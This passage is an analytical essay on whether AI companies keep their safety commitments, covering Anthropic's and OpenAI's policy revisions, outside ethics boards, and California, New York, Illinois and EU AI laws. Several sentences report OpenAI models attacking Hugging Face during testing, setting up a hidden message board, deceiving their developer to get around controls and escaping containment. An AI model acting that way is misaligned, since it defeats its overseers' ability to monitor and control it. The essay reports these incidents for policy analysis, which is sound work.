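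Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defense work. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that this ruling still stood. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

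Anthropic kept specific limits even though doing so lost it a major customer and led to months in court. That fits poorly with the view that companies drop their burdensome promises and keep the vague ones. Competition doesn't explain Anthropic's decision well either, because OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon while Anthropic held out. Anthropic may have gained some goodwill among its staff and other customers, but it could hardly have counted on gaining enough to justify a fight with the US government.

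The two promises also have different aims, which makes Anthropic's choices more consistent than they look. Anthropic can keep Claude out of autonomous weapons by refusing to supply it, whatever its rivals do, while a pause is meant to make the world safer and may fail if rivals carry on. But refusing to supply Claude may not make the world safer either if the Pentagon buys from someone else. Anthropic accepted that its refusal might not change the outcome, yet it used the same possibility as a reason to drop its promise to pause.

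### OpenAI's "critical" threshold

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The company said it would score models from low to critical in several areas of risk, and promised to stop developing any model that remained at "critical" after safeguards. When OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and decided to handle it through its rules for users and products. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

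OpenAI said it would use that permission only after confirming that the risks had really changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and making sure that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the rival's. Anthropic had introduced a similar provision in October 2024, about a year after ruling out other companies' models as an excuse. Each company could therefore lower its standards in response to the other, though both promised to acknowledge doing so.

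Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI would still "halt further development" of critical models until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, some safety experts thought the company might already have passed the point where this commitment applied. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the clause as requiring OpenAI to put the safeguards in place before continuing. But "specified" could also mean that OpenAI only had to write them down, which takes much less time.

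Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had determined that its unreleased model Astra posed a critical cybersecurity risk, and had paused parts of development for safety reasons for the first time. OpenAI's own account was more cautious, saying that it had preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the critical threshold and that it had temporarily slowed its work because of this evidence and the Hugging Face attack.

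OpenAI isolated its research computers and also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued, as did some of Astra's training and testing on computers that met the new security rules.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads "may". If Astra had reached the threshold, continuing even some of its training is hard to reconcile with a halt, unless OpenAI had already specified the necessary standards. If OpenAI just could not rule this out, the clause did not strictly apply and the company did more than it had to. A better clause would cover uncertain cases, because a company will rarely be sure that a model has just become critical. Anthropic had found the same problem with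 its own thresholds.

OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research and did not use a rival's conduct as a reason to continue. It paused training again after another model escaped in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But OpenAI had announced in August that it would rewrite the framework. The new version should show whether a critical model still requires a halt and whether OpenAI has raised the threshold above what Astra can do.

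### Scoring the companies

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments, including testing before release, protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and reporting a model's limits. Sixteen companies eventually signed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored the companies on these commitments, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

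The study measured public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still protect its models. A company that kept every promise but published proof of only half would score about the same as one that kept half and proved it. This limits the study, but it is also a fair criticism of the companies, because the public can't rely on a promise that nobody can check. The problem is probably worst for security, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defenses in detail.

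At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, another group of companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to publish safety frameworks. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Anthropic's 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with that commitment, which makes no exception for cases where competitors are careless.

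*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best existing practices from all 12 would have scored 52 percent, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. But the study graded only the documents, so the scores don't show whether a company followed its framework or how careful it was in practice.

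The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, got grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI much smarter than people. The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so its choice of indicators may be stricter than a neutral body's, and the grades depend partly on how fully each company answers a survey. This edition also predates Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's actions in the summer of 2026.

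Some companies came out well ahead of others in all three exercises, which is difficult to explain by an industry-wide race alone. None of the exercises tracked the same promise through several versions, so they can't show whether companies weaken promises that become burdensome.

### Revision as learning or as retreat

Companies have good reasons to revise their promises. Anthropic wrote its first policy when its models were essentially chatbots, and it could not have known which tests would prove useless. Holding it to every detail of that policy would have produced more rushed testing every three months. It has also tightened some rules. In April 2026 it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. According to the change log in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company revised the policy four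 times in less than five months, so a single change is weak evidence of its direction.

The case that companies have retreated from their commitments is that the largest changes have mostly weakened them. Google removed its list, OpenAI allowed itself to respond to rivals, and Anthropic gave up its unconditional pause. Companies also tend to find a rule unrealistic at about the time it starts to constrain them, as Anthropic did with its rule on insiders in May 2025. Competition was part of the explanation at both Google and Anthropic. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

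The reason a company gives for changing a commitment can help show whether it is retreating. If it has learned that a test doesn't work, it can publish the result and replace the test with a better one for the same danger. Anthropic's longer testing interval fits this description, and so does its argument about biology, up to a point. Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is a reason for different tests, but it doesn't by itself justify dropping the promise to stop. Competition is a different kind of reason because the danger stays the same. By this standard, Google's revision looks like a retreat, while Anthropic's looks like partly a retreat and partly a response to what it learned.

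It would help if a company that changed a rule also published what the old rule would have required of its current models. Anthropic could do this for the threshold it met in November. If the 2025 policy would have allowed the company to continue, the public has lost little from the change so far. If that policy would have required a longer stop than the six weeks Anthropic chose, readers could see how much the company gained from the change.

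Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise because it could not rely on its rivals, so by its own argument it should be willing to make a firm one again if they join it. In November 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits and cross each one only after reaching a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training.

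Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He also warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a lab could stay below the limit while its models became much more capable. The objection is technically sound, and Anthropic could answer it by proposing a measure that also reflects reinforcement learning and by naming a level at which it would stop.

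## Whether outside boards and laws have given review more force

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI could rewrite their promises because nobody outside the companies could hold them to the old wording. An outside board or a law might change that. Companies have tried outside boards since 2014, and in 2025 California passed the first US state law on the safety of the most capable models.

### Boards of outsiders

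| Board | What it could decide | What it could see | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board, agreed in 2014 | Reportedly, the use of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built | Never disclosed | Faded out without an announcement |
| DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers, 2016 | Nothing binding, but it could publish its findings | Staff, contracts and software | DeepMind ended it when Google took over the health work |
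| Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, 2019 | Advice only | Nothing, because it never met | Google dissolved it after nine days |
| Axon's AI ethics board, 2018 | Advice only, but it could publish its findings | Some product plans before launch | Nine members resigned in June 2022 |

DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of selling their laboratory to Google. In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, The Economist's sister magazine, that a legal agreement gave this board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created. No other board in the table had as much power on paper, but the agreement covered a technology that did not exist. Google never named the members, so outsiders could not ask them what they had reviewed. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had rejected DeepMind's long-running request for more independence,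 and that a group made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

DeepMind Health's reviewers had much better access. The company had built an app that used the records of 1.6 million patients to warn hospital doctors about kidney injuries, and it invited nine public figures to examine its work. They could question staff and read contracts, and they signed no confidentiality agreements. They also commissioned their own security audit and published the findings. In their second report, in June 2018, they pressed DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its relationship with Google. That November, Google announced that it would absorb the team behind the app. DeepMind then disbanded the panel, explaining that it had been designed for a British company.

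Google appointed eight people to a council that was to meet four times in 2019 and advise on subjects such as face recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements on transgender people and immigrants. Google ended the council on April 4, saying it "can't function as we wanted", so it is unknown whether the company would have followed its advice. The dispute does show a weakness of company-appointed boards, which is that the company decides who speaks for the public.

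The board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had more effect. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. The board objected publicly, and the chief executive paused the project shortly before nine members resigned. The pause seems to have resulted from public criticism rather than the board's vote. The 2019 agreement did not last. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon cameras with face recognition.

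Meta has given its Oversight Board the power to overturn the company's decisions on individual posts, but the board's policy advice is not binding, and it does not approve product launches. Some researchers have proposed algorithm review boards modeled on the committees that review university research. Deng and colleagues found that such boards remain rare in companies and often lack clear authority or resources.

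### What the state laws require

California sets out its duties for developers in SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, share much of its wording. All three apply to developers of "frontier" models, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties.

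| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| **Safety framework** | Publish it and comply with it | Same | Same |
| **Critical safety incidents** | Report within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| **Imminent danger to life** | Report within 24 hours | Same | Same |
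| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| **Yearly independent audit** | No | No | Yes |
| **Highest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The most important change is that a large developer can now face a penalty for breaking its own safety framework, which used to be a voluntary commitment. The developer still writes the framework, and although it must explain how it sets thresholds and reduces catastrophic risk, none of the three laws sets the thresholds. It can also weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, published with a long explanation, is roughly what the California law requires. Making these commitments enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less.

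The laws improve timing by requiring a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the day it releases the model. A large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments. A developer that published a frontier model's card three weeks after launch, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now be breaking the law. But the laws set no minimum period for testing, so a developer could finish its assessment on the morning of the launch.

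They also cover models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from that use. This matters because the Hugging Face attack happened during testing, before any release.

It is less clear whether that attack was a "critical safety incident". Most of the definition concerns death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe. An attack that hurt nobody would probably have to qualify under the remaining category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The models set up a hidden message board and escaped twice, which seems to count as such deception, but a company's lawyers could still dispute whether the risk increased "materially".

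### Who can speak up, and to whom

California's law would give only limited help to Dave, who told Ali and colleagues that he feared having to become a whistleblower without protection. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

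These are serious protections for people on safety teams. But a fairness specialist who objected to a biased lending model would usually have to rely on other laws, because bias is not a catastrophic risk under the statute. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 said he was fired for messages to METR, an outside evaluator. The new provision probably would not have covered those messages, because outside evaluators are not on the list of people an employee can report to.

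### What an auditor would find

Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring a yearly audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

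Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. That is only partly right, because the audit measures compliance with the law, which mostly means compliance with the developer's own framework. An auditor could easily catch a developer that wasn't following its own policies, but a developer that faithfully ran a useless test could pass.

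The audit might do more to strengthen reviewers' authority. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for them. An outsider with access to the records could check whether those staff had ever delayed a launch, which companies rarely disclose. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be rehired the next year. Deng and colleagues warn that evaluations commissioned by a company are not truly independent, because the company chooses the assessments and sets their terms.

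### How the laws became milder

None of the three laws lets an official approve or refuse a model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer, because it barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required annual safety reviews, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final text drops the ban, though a large developer must still review its framework at least once a year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths. A first violation can now cost $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The governor had pushed for much lower penalties, according to the New York Law Journal (2025), which called the resulting stakes "modest".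 The amendment became law in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

California's governor had already vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower. In Illinois, legislators amended SB 315 to meet concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others, and moved its start from 2027 to 2028, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The House approved the amended bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

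A penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. A company that expected to gain more than the fine from a shorter review would still have a financial reason to break the rule, though bad publicity or a lawsuit by the attorney general might worry it more. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also add reporting rules, so the act could become stricter without another vote.

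The federal government could also block or override California's AI law, SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes the governor defending state action "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". But IAPP describes a White House order that sought to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

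### What the EU requires and what it postponed

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers many of the everyday harms that the state laws leave out. It bans some uses, including social scoring and most software that infers the emotions of employees or students. The ban on social scoring is one of the red lines that Metzinger had failed to get into the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines.

For "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, the act requires something much closer to what companies describe as ethical review. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine its data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. It must meet these requirements before it sells the system, and can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue if it doesn't. But a company that sells hiring software checks its own compliance. The act involves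 an outside assessor mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need one, such as many medical devices.

These duties were due to begin for most high-risk uses in August 2026. In July an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, which is a fair reason for some delay.

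Separate duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. At the end of 2026, the law requires review of a model that might help someone build a weapon, while the act's main duties for a tool that ranks job applicants are still a year away. Laws against discrimination already apply to that tool, but they mostly let people complain after they have been harmed.

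### Whether legal duties change what companies do

The best evidence that laws have given review more force comes from ethics workers who told Ahlawat and colleagues that citing a regulation was their most effective argument. Some companies created whole teams to meet legal requirements on model documentation or fair ad delivery. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners in Europe were consistently more aware of responsible AI than those elsewhere, and often credited EU rules for this.

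Privacy is the closest precedent, and a less encouraging one. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, the legal scholar Waldman found that technology companies hired privacy professionals and then limited their contact with product teams. Their work produced a great deal of documentation but weak protection for users. Waldman's explanation, which builds on Edelman's research on employment discrimination law, runs as follows:

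1. Legislators write a vague rule that concentrates on procedures. The GDPR, for example, lets a company process personal data for its "legitimate interests" but says little about what those are.
2. The company's lawyers and compliance staff decide what the rule means in practice, and they choose something the company can live with.
3. Judges and regulators, who lack a more specific standard, begin to mention these procedures in their decisions, then treat them as relevant evidence.
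4. Eventually they accept the procedures as compliance, whether or not anyone is better protected.

The state AI laws are open to the same process. Each requires a developer to explain how its framework incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so the largest companies can help set the standard that officials later apply to them. But privacy law did have an effect, since privacy came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns. Laws seem fairly good at getting companies to give an issue attention and staff, but less reliable at producing the intended result.

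According to Deng and colleagues, companies in the regulated fields of finance, healthcare and human resources often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

Audits have a similar problem. Ali and colleagues cite a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which 80 percent of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody carried out. The figure includes any auditor with at least one such recommendation, so it doesn't measure how much of the advice companies ignored. It does show that an audit alone often isn't enough to get every recommendation adopted. SB 315 requires the auditor to recommend improvements where the developer has fallen short, but it doesn't require the developer to adopt them.

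### Paperwork, narrow rules and large companies

The objection that law produces paperwork is therefore strong, though it applies mainly to laws about procedure. Ahlawat and colleagues recommend specific standards for accuracy, fairness and explainability, with real consequences for missing them. Deng and colleagues worry that fixed requirements soon go out of date, and would rather make companies justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. The two proposals suit different harms. Legislators could specify how to measure a hiring tool's treatment of men and women, because the measure will still make sense in five years, but they would struggle to do this for a model's ability to evade its monitors.

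Another objection is that companies will do what the law lists and neglect the rest, as some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees saw happen. Compliance can also cause harm. Blocking certain identity terms, for example, reduces a company's legal risk but can erase the groups those terms describe. However, costly fairness work that didn't reduce legal risk already had little chance of approval, so having no list would not have protected people from the harms it leaves out. The objection therefore supports adding to the list more than it supports removing it.

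Critics also argue that regulation favors large companies, which can afford the lawyers. The state laws largely avoid this by placing their heaviest duties on developers above the revenue threshold. The objection is stronger against the EU's high-risk rules, which cover small companies too, and Deng and colleagues found that start-ups already struggle most to find time and staff for this work. But a small company that sells hiring software can harm an applicant as much as a large one can, so exempting small companies would leave applicants less protected.
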